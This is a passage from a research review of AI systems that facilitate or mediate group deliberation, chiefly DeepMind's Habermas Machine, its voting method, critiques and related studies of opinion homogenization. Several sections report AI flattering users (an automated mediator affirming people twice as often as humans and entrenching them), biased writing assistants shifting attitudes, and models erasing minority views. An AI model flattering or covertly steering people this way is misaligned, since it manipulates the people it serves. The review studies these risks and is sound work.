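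The other experiments show the same mismatch. In the hiring task, people preferred the shared facilitator to the private ones, although both led to the same number of correct decisions. Participants rated Liu and colleagues' trained facilitator as less productive than the expert-written ones, even though they reported less friction with it. These participants started with lower expectations of AI, but that explains only part of the difference in ratings. ArgumentBot broadened discussions, but people rated those discussions as less representative.

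Satisfaction still matters, since people will abandon a facilitator they dislike. But Parisi and colleagues point out that developers often train and select language models using people's preferences. A facilitator trained or selected this way could talk more and make people feel included while the same members still dominate the discussion.

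## AI systems that write common-ground statements

An AI facilitator can influence what a group decides, but the members still talk to one another. With the Habermas Machine, built at the research company Google DeepMind, members instead give their opinions privately and vote on statements the system drafts.

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) compare their AI system to a mediator who meets each party alone before proposing terms that all of them might accept. They named it after Habermas because, as they summarize him, he proposed that rational people will reach agreement if they deliberate under ideal conditions.

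### From private opinions to a group statement

In the experiments, groups of about five British adults went online and considered three questions in an hour, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each question took about 15 minutes:

1. Each person privately wrote an opinion, averaging 65 words.
2. A language model drafted 16 candidate statements from these opinions.
3. A second model predicted how each person would rank the 16 candidates, judging by what that person had written.
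4. The software counted the predicted rankings as votes and kept the winner. It repeated the drafting and voting several times to give the group a choice.
5. The group members ranked the surviving statements themselves, and the software found the winner with the same voting method.
6. Each person privately wrote a critique of the winner. The models used the critiques to produce revised statements, which the members ranked again.
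7. Everyone chose between the original winner and the revised one.

Participants knew that an algorithm had written the statements. They never exchanged a message, and learned what the others thought only from the statements.

Both models were versions of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model from 2022. The researchers trained the writer on statements that earlier participants had rated highly, and the predictor on earlier participants' rankings. The predictor gives each statement $s$ a score $r(s)$ for a particular person. In the standard model of choice it uses, the probability that this person prefers $s$ to another statement $t$ is

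$$P(s \succ t) = \frac{e^{r(s)}}{e^{r(s)} + e^{r(t)}}$$

If one statement scores a point higher than another, the person should prefer it about 73% of the time. The software then keeps only the order of the scores, so a strong preference counts no more than a mild one.

### Counting the predicted votes

A language model that writes 16 statements from the same five opinions will probably produce some near-duplicates, which can split the vote. The Habermas Machine therefore counts ranked votes with the Schulze method, which prevents identical options from splitting support.

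Suppose nine people are using the system and must choose between three statements. The model predicts these rankings:

| People | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 3 | B | C | A |
| 2 | C | A | B |

The method starts by comparing the statements in pairs. A beats B by 6 to 3, B beats C by 7 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 4. These results form a cycle, so whichever statement wins, a majority would have preferred one of the others.

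To break the cycle, the method compares paths of victories from one statement to another. A path's strength is the number of votes the winner received in its weakest victory. A beats B directly with 6 votes, so that path has a strength of 6. The path from B back to A has a strength of 5, because B beats C with 7 votes and C beats A with 5. A therefore finishes ahead of B.

| Pair | Strongest path | Strongest path in the other direction | Ahead |
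|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A→B: 6 | B→C→A: 5 | A |
| A and C | A→B→C: 6 | C→A: 5 | A |
| B and C | B→C: 7 | C→A→B: 5 | B |

A finishes ahead of both rivals and wins. Suppose the model had instead written two nearly identical versions of A, and A's four supporters had split evenly between them. If only first choices counted, each version would get two votes and B would win with three. Under the Schulze method, one version of A would still win, as long as everyone ranked the two versions next to each other.

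### Compared with human mediators

The paper's total of 5,734 participants covers the whole project and appears to include 2,473 people who supplied training data. The comparison with human mediators involved 439 people in 75 groups. In each group, the researchers randomly chose one member to be the mediator, trained that person to write group statements, and paid a bonus for each one the group preferred to the machine's. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time.

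This is a modest lead over amateurs, and professional mediators might have done better. The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words against 105 for the human ones, which helped their ratings somewhat. After adjusting for length, Tessler and colleagues still found that people agreed more strongly with the machine's statements.

Another 155 people, who had not taken part in the discussions, also rated the statements. Compared with the statements written by people, they found the machine's clearer, more informative, better at capturing the majority's view and less likely to reflect the writer's own opinion. Their ratings did not differ significantly on how fairly the statements summarized the group or whether they included the minority's view. The researchers consider the machine's speed more important than outperforming people, because it needed seconds for a task that took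 a person several minutes.

### What made the statements popular

The researchers also tested versions of the machine with parts removed. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that the simulated election contributed most to producing statements that groups strongly endorsed. Much of the machine's success therefore came from choosing among many drafts by predicted approval, rather than from writing any single draft well.

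The specially trained Chinchilla models also outperformed Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer general-purpose model that the researchers had only given instructions. The team collected its data between January and August 2023, and Gemini 1.5 dates from 2024, so neither that result nor the 56% figure is a good guide to how current models would perform.

Critiques also improved the statements. Across the three main experiments, with 1,692 participants, people chose the revised statement over the original 64–68% of the time. They might have preferred it just because they had put more work into it, so the researchers had another 245 people write critiques and then rank new statements, some of which the machine had written without using the critiques. People ranked statements higher when the machine had used their critiques.

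### Less division within groups

Before and after the session, participants privately rated how far they agreed with a position on each question, such as "Taxes are too high". The researchers scored each group by subtracting the percentage of members on one side from the percentage on the other. A group of five that splits 3–2 scores 20, a 4–1 split scores 60, and unanimity scores 100.

In the three main experiments, the average score rose by about 6 to 9 points. In a group of five where everyone takes a side, one person switching from the smaller side to the larger one adds 40 points to the group's score. An average rise of 8 points is therefore equivalent to one such switch in every five groups. The share of unanimous groups in the first experiment rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. These scores measure only which side people are on, so they don't capture how far apart people are or affective polarization.

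Reading other people's views doesn't seem to explain the change. In a comparison experiment, 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without seeing any group statement, and their groups did not become less divided. The change also doesn't seem to require AI. In an exploratory analysis, groups that had preferred the human mediator's statement to the machine's converged to a similar extent. The change may depend on a good summary of the group's common ground, whether a person or an AI writes it.

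Participants' own accounts are harder to interpret. In 60% of rounds, they said their view had not changed, and in 30% they said it had moved closer to the group's. Yet in two thirds of rounds they said the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original opinion did. Some may have changed their minds without noticing, and others may have thought the machine wrote better than they did.

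### How much weight did minorities get?

The researchers used software that turns text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They placed each opinion and group statement on a line between "agree" and "disagree", then estimated how much weight the minority's opinions had in the statement's position. On average, minorities made up 29% of a group, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statement and 0.36 after the critiques.

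This is good evidence that critiques gave minorities more influence over the text, at least on average. But the measure captures which way a statement leans, and a statement can lean towards the minority's view without including the best argument for it.

People's opinions tended to move toward the majority view. In groups that began divided, the majority grew in 29–32% of rounds and the minority in 20–26%. The researchers found no sign that groups shifted because they had seen more statements favouring the majority. Perhaps some people found it easier to join the larger side once the statement had acknowledged their concerns.

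### A representative sample

Most participants came from a crowdsourcing website. To test the machine on a more representative group, the researchers recruited a group of 200 people that matched the British population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. They worked with the Sortition Foundation, which organizes citizens' assemblies, to find them. In April and May 2023, these people attended three weekly one-hour sessions online and considered nine questions. The researchers call this a virtual citizens' assembly, although it had no expert testimony or fact-finding.

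Participants again endorsed the statements and became less divided within their groups. Because every group considered the same questions, the researchers could also look for changes across the whole sample.

| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Try to reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
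| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero | 75% | 80% |

The evidence is strongest for the changes in views on prisons and asylum. Views on Brexit did not change, and a shift against free childcare from birth was too small to distinguish from chance.

A biased model could also have pushed separate groups in the same direction. The researchers tested this by checking whether groups moved further towards a position when the machine's statements leaned that way. They found no significant relationship, but the estimate was positive and imprecise, so the test doesn't rule out some bias. A small push in the same direction, repeated across thousands of groups, could reduce the variety of opinion in a population.

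### Is this deliberation?

Critics' best argument is based on the importance of the simulated election. If the machine works mainly by predicting what each person will approve of, then approval shows that the predictions were good but doesn't show that anyone weighed any reasons.

Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the designers of the Habermas Machine have misread Habermas. On this reading, communicative action requires people to be open to agreement, but it doesn't require them to reach it. Habermas even called consensus "unattainable" and thought that any decision should stay open to challenge. The Habermas Machine always ends with a group statement, so a group can't end by concluding that its members want incompatible things, although that might be the most useful thing it could learn.

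On this view, the machine also leaves out what makes deliberation worthwhile, because participants can't ask each other for reasons, challenge a premise or answer an objection. If someone objects to a statement, the machine changes the wording, but nobody has to defend the original claim or admit that it was wrong. Palomo Hernández concludes that when people change their minds, they are responding to a text designed to be acceptable to them rather than to an argument with another person.

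Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but questions what kind of agreement a consensus generator produces, how morally inclusive it is, and what idea of rationality it assumes. Habermas himself said that the researchers had misunderstood his theory and seemed to be using his name for publicity, according to *Habermas distances himself from Google's “Habermas Machine”* (2025), a blog post about an article in the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*.

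People may also endorse the same statement without much shared reasoning. In BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation*, the technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra notes that the experiments did not measure whether participants came to respect, trust or understand their opponents. He asks whether the machine just finds "a linguistic compromise" that leaves the underlying tensions unresolved. For example, people on both sides of the voting-age debate could endorse the sentence "Young people deserve a real say in decisions that affect them", with some thinking of votes at 16 and others of youth councils. Flechtner's AI agents give reason to take this worry seriously, because their discussions scored well for quality but produced little gain in shared reasoning.

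The experiments partly address this criticism. Participants rated their own positions separately from the group statement, and those ratings converged, so the effect wasn't limited to approval of the statement. People who endorsed the final statement more strongly were also more influenced by the other members' initial positions. These results don't show why participants' positions changed, but measuring each group's Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) before and after would help to find out.

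Some of Palomo Hernández's objections fit the current machine better than others. One is that the machine treats fairness as maximizing the group's average satisfaction. That applies better to a 2022 predecessor, which added up predicted approval scores, than to the current machine, whose Schulze method relies only on rankings. Palomo Hernández also objects that an AI system and its designers chose the questions, but concedes that people could use the machine for their own questions.

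### What the designers concede

The designers, Tessler and colleagues, reply to some of these points in a 2026 paper, which they first presented in April 2025. The paper cites Sætra but doesn't discuss Volpe or Palomo Hernández. They ask whether AI could ease Fishkin's trilemma between equality, participation and deliberation.

They accept that people who never meet have little chance to build trust or empathy. They think privacy has compensating benefits, because people may be more honest when nobody can judge them. They leave open whether people need personal relationships to produce a good proposal or to accept it over the long term. They also cite surveys in which participants mostly felt that they had influenced the result and almost never felt pressured to adopt a view. However, as with AI facilitators, people can feel that they had influence without being able to tell whether they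 did.

On agreement, they reply that common ground can consist of propositions people accept for the sake of discussion without deeply believing them. A statement could list what the group agrees and disagrees on, and people could use it as an agenda for their next discussion. They also stress that the machine's statements are proposals for people to revise or reject, not binding decisions.

This is a good description of what a statement-writer could do, but a less convincing defence of the Habermas Machine. It selects the statement with the most predicted support, so it will report a disagreement only if the members are likely to prefer a statement that does. To reveal disagreements, a designer would need to reward statements for describing them accurately.

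The paper concedes several other weaknesses:

- The original machine did not check facts, so it could turn ill-informed opinions into an ill-informed statement.
- The model that predicts rankings may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to express their views.
- Nothing ensured that the candidate statements covered a wide range of views, beyond a check for exact duplicates.
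- With large groups, seeking the most endorsement might produce short, bland statements.

For large groups, they suggest working in stages. The machine could divide 1,000 residents into 100 virtual tables of ten, write a statement for each table, then combine the statements ten at a time until one remained. Residents could inspect the statement at each stage, which would make it easier to notice where an opinion had disappeared. Nobody had tested this on a real decision when they proposed it.

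The machine's designers also assume that people are sincere, and they don't know how well it would work if people could gain by misrepresenting their views. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) reports that people can manipulate such systems through the text they submit.

In *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, Zaghouani (2026) proposes a design that would make statements easier to challenge. The software would link each clause to the contributions that seem to have shaped it. It would test a link by rewriting the statement without that contribution and checking whether the clause changed. Every statement would include a line naming an unresolved conflict of values, and participants could dispute any clause that misrepresented them. People, not the AI, would approve the final text. Habermas's rules require that participants have the right to question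 claims. The design would give them some of that right, though they would be questioning a text instead of another person. It is still a blueprint, so it isn't yet clear whether people would use the rights it gives them.

### Protecting minorities when there is no fixed list of options

The weight of 0.36 for minorities is an average, so no particular group is guaranteed any weight. In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) argue that the Schulze method is poorly suited to finding common ground because it lets a slight majority override everyone else. For example, a statement that 60 of 100 people rank first wins even if the other 40 rank it last.

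They propose giving every group of people a veto in proportion to its size. The usual way to define such a veto is to count the options, but a language model can write an almost unlimited number of statements. Chooi and colleagues instead weight each possible statement by how likely the model is to write it. A coalition $T$ out of $n$ people can block a statement if all of its members prefer every statement in some set $S$, and

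$$\mu(S) > 1 - \frac{|T|}{n} + \epsilon$$

Here $\mu(S)$ is the probability that the model's next statement is in $S$, and $\epsilon$ is a small margin of error. In the example, the 40 opponents prefer almost everything else the model might write, so $\mu(S)$ is close to 1, well above the required 0.6, and they can block the statement. One person in a hundred could block a statement only if they preferred about 99% of the alternatives to it.

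A simple procedure finds a statement that no coalition can block. The software samples many statements, then repeatedly picks a person at random and deletes that person's least favourite of those remaining, until one statement is left. The number of statements it needs depends on the margin of error, not on the size of the population, but it can still be large. For a margin of 0.1 and a 95% chance of success, the formula in the proof gives about 10,800 statements, compared with the 16 in each of the Habermas Machine's simulated elections.

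Much smaller samples worked well in simulations. Chooi and colleagues had a language model play 100 voters with different backgrounds and write 100 statements on each of six topics. They gave each voting rule only 20 of the voters and 20 of the statements, then calculated the smallest margin at which no coalition among all 100 voters could block the winner. A smaller margin is better. On abortion, the average was 0.001 for a rule based on vetoes and 0.011 for the Schulze method. Choosing the statement with the most first choices scored 0.087, worse than choosing at random (0.061).

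The Schulze method's typical winner was therefore almost as safe from a veto as the other rule's. The case for replacing the method depends more on its worst outcomes than on its typical ones. The simulations also show a risk in skipping the vote and asking a language model to write one statement from the 20 opinions. On abortion, this approach scored 0.006 with a mixed population but 0.231 when all the simulated voters were conservative. The rule based on vetoes scored 0.001 in both cases.

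Real voters may be less predictable than simulated ones. The guarantee also depends on which statements the model tends to write. If it rarely writes anything that a minority likes, the minority will have too few preferred alternatives to block a bad statement. And if software predicts a minority's rankings inaccurately, as could happen in the Habermas Machine's simulated elections, that minority may end up vetoing the wrong statements. Even when it works, a veto protects people from the statements they most dislike, but it doesn't ensure that the winner includes their views.

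### Sending an AI in your place

The Habermas Machine requires people to write their own opinions and critiques. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website of the same name, where AI agents do this for people. Each agent interviews its user and stores what it learns in a profile. It can join discussions while the user is away, write an opinion on the user's behalf, propose group statements and rank other agents' proposals. The software picks a winning statement with the Schulze method and recalculates the result whenever an agent's rankings change. Users can edit anything their agent has written, and each week they receive an email request to review one of its actions.

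When Low and colleagues analysed the site, it had hosted 140 discussions, with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. To see how well agents expressed their users' individual views, they measured how similar the opinions within each discussion were, on a scale where 1 means practically identical. The average was 0.745 when agents wrote opinions from stored profiles and 0.649 when they first interviewed their users about the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written without an interview began with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is".

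This suggests that agents fill gaps in their information about users with the underlying model's typical output. Longer profiles did not make opinions more distinctive. But only 33 opinions in the comparison came from interviews, and users who completed one may already have held more unusual views. Similarity is also an imperfect test of accuracy, since users may actually agree with each other.

Users are supposed to catch any mistakes, but of 91 people whose agents ran on the site and had submitted an opinion, only 8 had ever revised one. The others may have been satisfied, or may never have looked. Correcting an agent's profile affects only future discussions, so the user has to find and fix each earlier opinion by hand, which becomes more work as the agent joins more discussions.

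The site's group statements also show how hard it is to write something both popular and useful. Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing a statement for ten discussions, using two language models as judges. Habermolt's own method produced the statements that best represented the agents' opinions, but the two judges gave them only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how easily a policymaker could act on them. A single model told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9 but represented the agents' opinions less well. People can object to a deadline or to who is expected to pay, so a system that rewards endorsement will tend to leave such details out.

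## Whether AI mediators make opinions more alike

On Habermolt, AI agents that had not interviewed their users about a topic often wrote opinions in nearly the same words. Researchers call such a loss of variety "homogenization", but they use the word for at least three different changes. Evidence for one can be weak evidence for the others.

### Three changes with one name

Members of a group may converge after hearing one another's reasons. If Lena explains that her father can't walk far, she, Priya and Tom may all come to favour closing the market square and reserving bays for disabled drivers. That would make their opinions more alike without changing opinions in the rest of the town.

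Many people may also adopt the same wording. Suppose a hundred residents write to the council, and one AI coach makes every letter "recognize the concerns of local businesses". The letters sound alike, although the writers may disagree as much as before. This can still do harm, because a councillor may no longer be able to tell the furious writers from the mildly annoyed ones.

Finally, one AI mediator may pull many separate groups towards its defaults, the positions and arguments a model tends to produce when nothing in the discussion leads it to others. A dozen groups that might have settled on a dozen different plans for the square on their own might, with the same mediator, all end up close to a Saturday closure with a review after six months.

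AI mediators can make opinions more alike across groups while satisfying every group. Members compare the final statement with their own opinions and with what the others said, and they would usually all accept any of a range of statements. If the mediator always picks the one nearest its default, nobody has a reason to complain. Only someone who compares groups can see the pattern, as was the case when AI facilitators shifted money away from one charity.

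### How much variety can disappear

Suppose residents rate the closure from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support), and their ratings have a variance of 4. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so a typical rating is about 2 points from the mean. The council puts people in random groups of four, so the group averages have a variance of 4/4 = 1. The other 3 units of variance come from differences between people in the same group.

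If each group converges on its own mean, the differences within groups vanish and the variance across the town falls from 4 to 1. Now suppose that one shared mediator also pulls every group halfway to the same point, $c$. A group whose mean was $m$ ends up at

$$\frac{m + c}{2}$$

This halves the distance between any two groups. Variance depends on squared distances, so it falls to a quarter of 1, or 0.25.

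| | Variance across the town | Where groups with means of 4 and 7 end up |
|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 4 | – |
| Each group converges on its own mean | 1 | 4 and 7 |
| A shared mediator also pulls each group halfway to 5 | 0.25 | 4.5 and 6 |

In the last two rows, all members of each group agree, so both outcomes would get a perfect score in a survey of agreement within groups. The fall from 4 to 1 can happen without AI, so a researcher measuring the shared mediator's influence should compare 0.25 with 1, not with 4.

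Real groups do more than average their members' opinions. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) asked 5,180 people at a live event to estimate quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, first alone and then in groups of five. Discussion made estimates more alike within groups but less alike between groups. Averaging four groups' answers gave about half the error of averaging 1,400 people's initial estimates.

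Averaging works best when groups err in different directions, because their errors then partly cancel out. If one mediator nudged every group towards overestimating a tower's height, adding more groups would not remove that error. A dispute about a market square has no correct answer, but if one mediator nudged every group towards the same view, it would still be misleading to count a hundred groups as a hundred separate judgments.

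### Talking to a chatbot alone

Hewitt and colleagues compared chatbots with deliberative polls in DeliberationBench. They recruited 4,088 Americans and used 65 proposals from earlier polls, some on US policy and some on how AI chatbots should behave. Each person rated the proposals on one topic before and after a conversation with one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.1. Three quarters of the participants discussed their topic, for ten minutes on average, and the rest talked about travel.

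Average opinion on the proposals tended to shift in the same direction as it had in the deliberative polls. People who talked about travel instead showed no evidence of this pattern, so it seems to come from discussing the topic. About 44% of those who discussed their topic said the conversation had changed their views.

The spread of opinion grew slightly, though. On the 0–10 scale, the standard deviation rose by 0.11 on the policy proposals and 0.10 on the chatbot proposals, whereas it had fallen by 0.13 in the original polls. The rise did not differ significantly from the change in the travel group (p = 0.07), so it is weak evidence that the conversations made opinions diverge. The gap between Democrats and Republicans, which had narrowed in the polls, barely changed (+0.03).

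Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the chatbots may have told people what they wanted to hear, but they did not test this. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a system that prepares people for mediation. The AI affirmed what people said in 36.6% of its messages, compared with 18.9% for human mediators. After talking to the AI, people rated the disputed issues as slightly more important than before, while those who talked to a human mediator rated them as less important. The researchers took this as a sign of entrenchment and rewrote the AI's instructions to challenge people more.

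DeliberationBench provides little evidence about convergence within a mediated group, because its participants each talked to a chatbot alone and never read other participants' opinions or a statement written for a group. Its results are therefore compatible with those of the Habermas Machine, which left groups less divided.

The study is more relevant to the risk that mediators push everyone in the same direction, which the stable spread does not rule out. If a mediator moved everyone up by one point, the variance would stay at exactly 4 although every opinion had changed. The six models had no significant overall differences in how they influenced opinion, even though participants rated them quite differently as conversation partners. Those common shifts are welcome if they came from good information, but if they came from a bias the models share, switching to another company's model would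 not have helped.

Private conversations may also have a different effect when a group discussion follows. In Li and colleagues' experiment with groups of three, the distance between the two most extreme members shrank by 0.56 points during the discussion when members had first talked to the reflective chatbot, compared with 0.45 after written reflection and 0.37 after an unrelated video. These figures cover only the discussion. People's total opinion change was no larger with the chatbot, so it seems to have affected the direction of the change more than its size.

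An AI can speed up agreement without deciding what people agree on. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) describes experiments in which AI agents joined groups as ordinary members. When agents made up a small share of a group, they adapted to the language people were already using and helped them converge faster. At an intermediate share, people and agents pushed toward different outcomes, which delayed agreement. The experiments used only one family of models, so these proportions may differ for other models.

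### When AI agents stand in for people

Agents that deliberate on people's behalf may be too similar even before discussion begins. Flechtner ran 1,320 discussions among groups of five AI agents on 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies. He measured diversity as the average distance between members' answers to the survey used for the DRI. Before discussion, this distance averaged 18.8 in human groups and about 6.5 in AI groups.

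Discussion also moved people's answers closer together, by 1.21 on average, but moved the agents' answers slightly apart, by 0.26 to 0.37. In the transcripts, the agents rarely defended incompatible positions. When they seemed to differ, they were usually elaborating different parts of the same view.

Some of this similarity comes from the setup. Flechtner gave every agent the same instructions and set the models to choose their most probable words, which reduces variation between copies of one model. But groups that combined models from different companies still scored only about 9.5.

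In a small pilot of 60 discussions, he also gave agents personas based on clusters of real participants' answers. The personas raised diversity to 27.7, well above the human level, so they may have exaggerated the differences between people. They did not improve the agents' shared reasoning. In human groups, agreement about policies rises more than agreement about considerations, but among these agents only agreement about considerations rose.

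Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, offer one explanation for why models leave out minority opinions. Suppose a share $p$ of the public holds opinion A and everyone else holds B. A model knows nothing about a particular user and answers A with probability $q$. Its chance of matching the user's opinion is

$$r = pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

Whenever $p$ is above one half, $r$ is highest at $q = 1$. If 60% of people hold A, a model that always answers A is right 60% of the time, while one that answers A 60% of the time is right only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Rewarding a model for accuracy could therefore teach it to give the majority's answer every time. If such a model voted on behalf of a hundred of these people, it would produce a hundred votes for A, although forty of them hold B.

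When Li, Li and Qiu asked GPT-4 and several Llama models to answer survey questions on abortion and immigration as members of particular groups, the models underrepresented minority opinions. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since unrepresentative training data could have the same effect. The calculation also assumes that the model has no information about the user's opinion. An agent that has just interviewed its user does, which may be why interviews made opinions on Habermolt more distinctive.

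Flechtner concludes that AI can support human deliberation but that current evidence doesn't justify treating agents as deliberators. That seems right for any process that counts deliberators. An assembly with 20 absent members could use 20 agents to suggest arguments those members might have made, but agreement among the agents would not add 20 votes.

### Writing with an opinionated assistant

A model can also influence people who do their own writing. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that suggested text in favour of social media, some had one that suggested text against it, and others wrote without AI. According to Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, people with a biased assistant were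 twice as likely as those without one to write a paragraph agreeing with it, and more likely to report the same opinion in a survey afterwards.

Sterling Williams-Ceci and Mor Naaman of Cornell Tech led two further experiments, with 2,582 people. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports that participants' attitudes again converged towards the assistant's position. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not prevent the shift. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the suggestions changed opinions more than ready-made arguments did, perhaps because people had written the biased view themselves.

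*Reactive Writers* (2026), which draws on logs from 1,291 writing sessions, describes how AI assistants might make opinions more alike. People who write with an assistant spend less effort recalling their own ideas and more judging and extending the ideas it suggests.

The researchers biased these assistants on purpose, so the experiments show what a biased coach could do rather than what an ordinary one does. An AI coach that suggests arguments also seems riskier than one that suggests politer wording. In the gun control chats, GPT-3 mostly changed the tone of messages people had already written, and those people's views on guns moved no more than the views of people in the control chats.

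### Fewer arguments and flatter prose

Models also seem to draw on a narrower range of arguments than people do. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,039 essays that people wrote for 195 *New York Times* debates with essays by five models on the same questions. In the human essays, 65.3% of main arguments were unique within their debate, compared with 3.4% in the models' essays. In the debate on whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models defended sensible hygiene while criticising the pursuit of sterility. The nine human writers' arguments included one about religious purification and another about the futility of controlling suburban life.

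The newspaper invited its writers, and an editor has good reason to choose people who will say different things, so ordinary residents would probably repeat one another more. The models were also given only the question, whereas a statement-writer starts with people's own opinions. But even among essays with the same main argument, 41.0% of the humans' supporting points were unique, compared with 9.1% of the models'. A mediator that adds its own reasons to short opinions may therefore make them more alike.

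In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026), 100 people wrote essays about whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them, chosen at random, could use an AI. Heavy use was associated with a nearly 70% increase in essays that took no side. But participants decided how much to use the AI, and people without a firm opinion may have relied on it more.

Their second comparison avoids that problem. They had three models revise 86 student essays from 2021 on self-driving cars, using the same expert feedback the students had received. The students had made small changes in various directions, while all three models made larger changes that moved the essays in a common direction. Even when told to correct only the grammar, the models could change the meaning. One student's statement that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" became "the drawbacks do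 not outweigh the benefits", which reverses the point, yet the paragraph still concluded that America wasn't ready for the cars.

Earlier experiments found that AI help can make people's writing more alike. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) summarizes several, including one by Doshi and Hauser in which AI-generated ideas improved individual stories but made them more similar. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) warns that the effect could reinforce itself, because uniform output changes what readers expect and what later models are trained on.

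### Is the loss of variety real?

Some widely used measurements of homogenization are unreliable. Researchers often use software that scores how similar texts are in meaning. Fengming Liu used this method in an earlier study and concluded that conservatives' Reddit comments became more alike after ChatGPT's release. Liu and Shu (2026) re-examined the same 6.06 million comments in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* and found that the method had mostly measured the comments' length.

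The same comments scored as more similar when cut to 150 words than when cut to 10, and the difference was eight times the reported effect. Replacing every comment with a random one of about the same length removed any real change in content, yet 81% of the effect remained. Controlling for length eliminated the effect. The two political camps had grown more alike between 2019 and 2022, before ChatGPT existed.

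This removes one piece of evidence but doesn't show that AI has no effect. *Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization on Reddit Was a Text-Length Artifact* (2026) notes that homogenization may occur elsewhere, or be too small for this kind of study to detect.

Another well-known claim, that different models give much the same answers to open-ended requests, has held up only in part. Jiang and colleagues called this an "Artificial Hivemind". Asked for a metaphor involving time, 25 models supposedly produced just two kinds of answer, a river and a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, tried a similar request on 15 newer models. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers and a weaver in only 13.6%, and there were many rarer comparisons.

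Schaeffer and colleagues mainly criticize Jiang and colleagues for using answers to unrelated requests as the baseline, since these are bound to be less similar than answers to the same request. They found that 20–32% of pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request passed the original similarity threshold. The original pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains. Without a set of human answers for comparison, nobody can say whether the models are more repetitive than people.

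The evidence about arguments is stronger than that from similarity scores because Kim, Chang and colleagues compared models with people and counted arguments. They used a model to judge whether two arguments overlapped, and its judgments matched those of human annotators on 93% of test pairs.

### What might preserve variety

Using several models is the easiest remedy, and it helps somewhat. In Flechtner's experiments, mixing model families closed about a quarter of the gap in diversity between AI and human groups. When Kim, Chang and colleagues explicitly asked for varied essays, a typical model recovered about half of the distinct human arguments, and five models together recovered 73.9%. The pooled models found 98.1% of the arguments that several people had made, but only 67.8% of those that one person had made. A mediator that relies on models for variety is therefore most likely to miss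 an objection that only one person raises.

Mixing models is less promising as a way to counter a bias they share. The six models in DeliberationBench influenced opinion in similar ways, and the three models that edited student essays all shifted the essays in the same direction. Averaging the models' outputs would leave any shared bias in place.

A minority report, which none of these studies tested, would let members who reject a group's statement publish their reasons beside it. The Habermas Machine gave minorities more than their proportional weight after critiques, but it blended their views into a single text, and an official reading that text may not recognize them as dissent. Since models often miss unusual arguments, the dissenters should write the report themselves or at least approve every line.

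A mediator could also produce several statements instead of one. Low and colleagues point to work by Fish and colleagues on choosing a set of statements that represents opinions in proportion to their support. With five statements for 100 people, for example, 20 people who share a view should get one statement that reflects it.

Polis goes further by mapping disagreement and leaving it unresolved. A map can reveal changes that an average hides. This is useful because, as *Beyond Polarization* (2026) argues, deliberation can rearrange opinions in ways that standard measures of polarization miss. But someone still has to describe the clusters of opinion on the map. *Agora* (2026) notes concerns that language models could misrepresent people when clustering and summarizing public input, and that whoever runs the models would gain too much power over how that input is interpreted. A map with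 badly written labels could mislead more people than a single statement, because it looks neutral.

Audits across groups are the only one of these remedies that would directly detect whether a mediator pushes different groups in the same direction. An organizer could randomly assign some groups to the AI mediator and others to human facilitators, then compare the average result and how much results vary between groups. The comparison needs human facilitators because different models may share a bias. It should also use private survey answers where possible, since similarity scores for statements could reflect only the statements' length.

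Such an audit would need far fewer groups to detect a strong pull than a weak one. In the market square example, a pull halfway to a common point cuts the variance between groups from 1 to 0.25. If the groups' results follow a bell curve, about 20 groups of each kind would give a good chance of detecting that. A pull of one tenth of the way would cut the variance only to 0.81, which would take roughly 700 groups of each kind to detect. A company whose mediator serves thousands of groups could run an audit that large, but a single town couldn't.

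### Convergence as the aim

Defenders of deliberation can reply that reasoning together is supposed to make people's opinions more alike. Lindell says researchers normally see moderation as desirable, because it means people with extreme opinions have found some merit in other positions. If half the town wrongly believes that the bakery lost money during the roadworks, correcting the mistake should bring opinions closer together, both within each group and between groups. A smaller spread of opinion at either level therefore doesn't prove manipulation.

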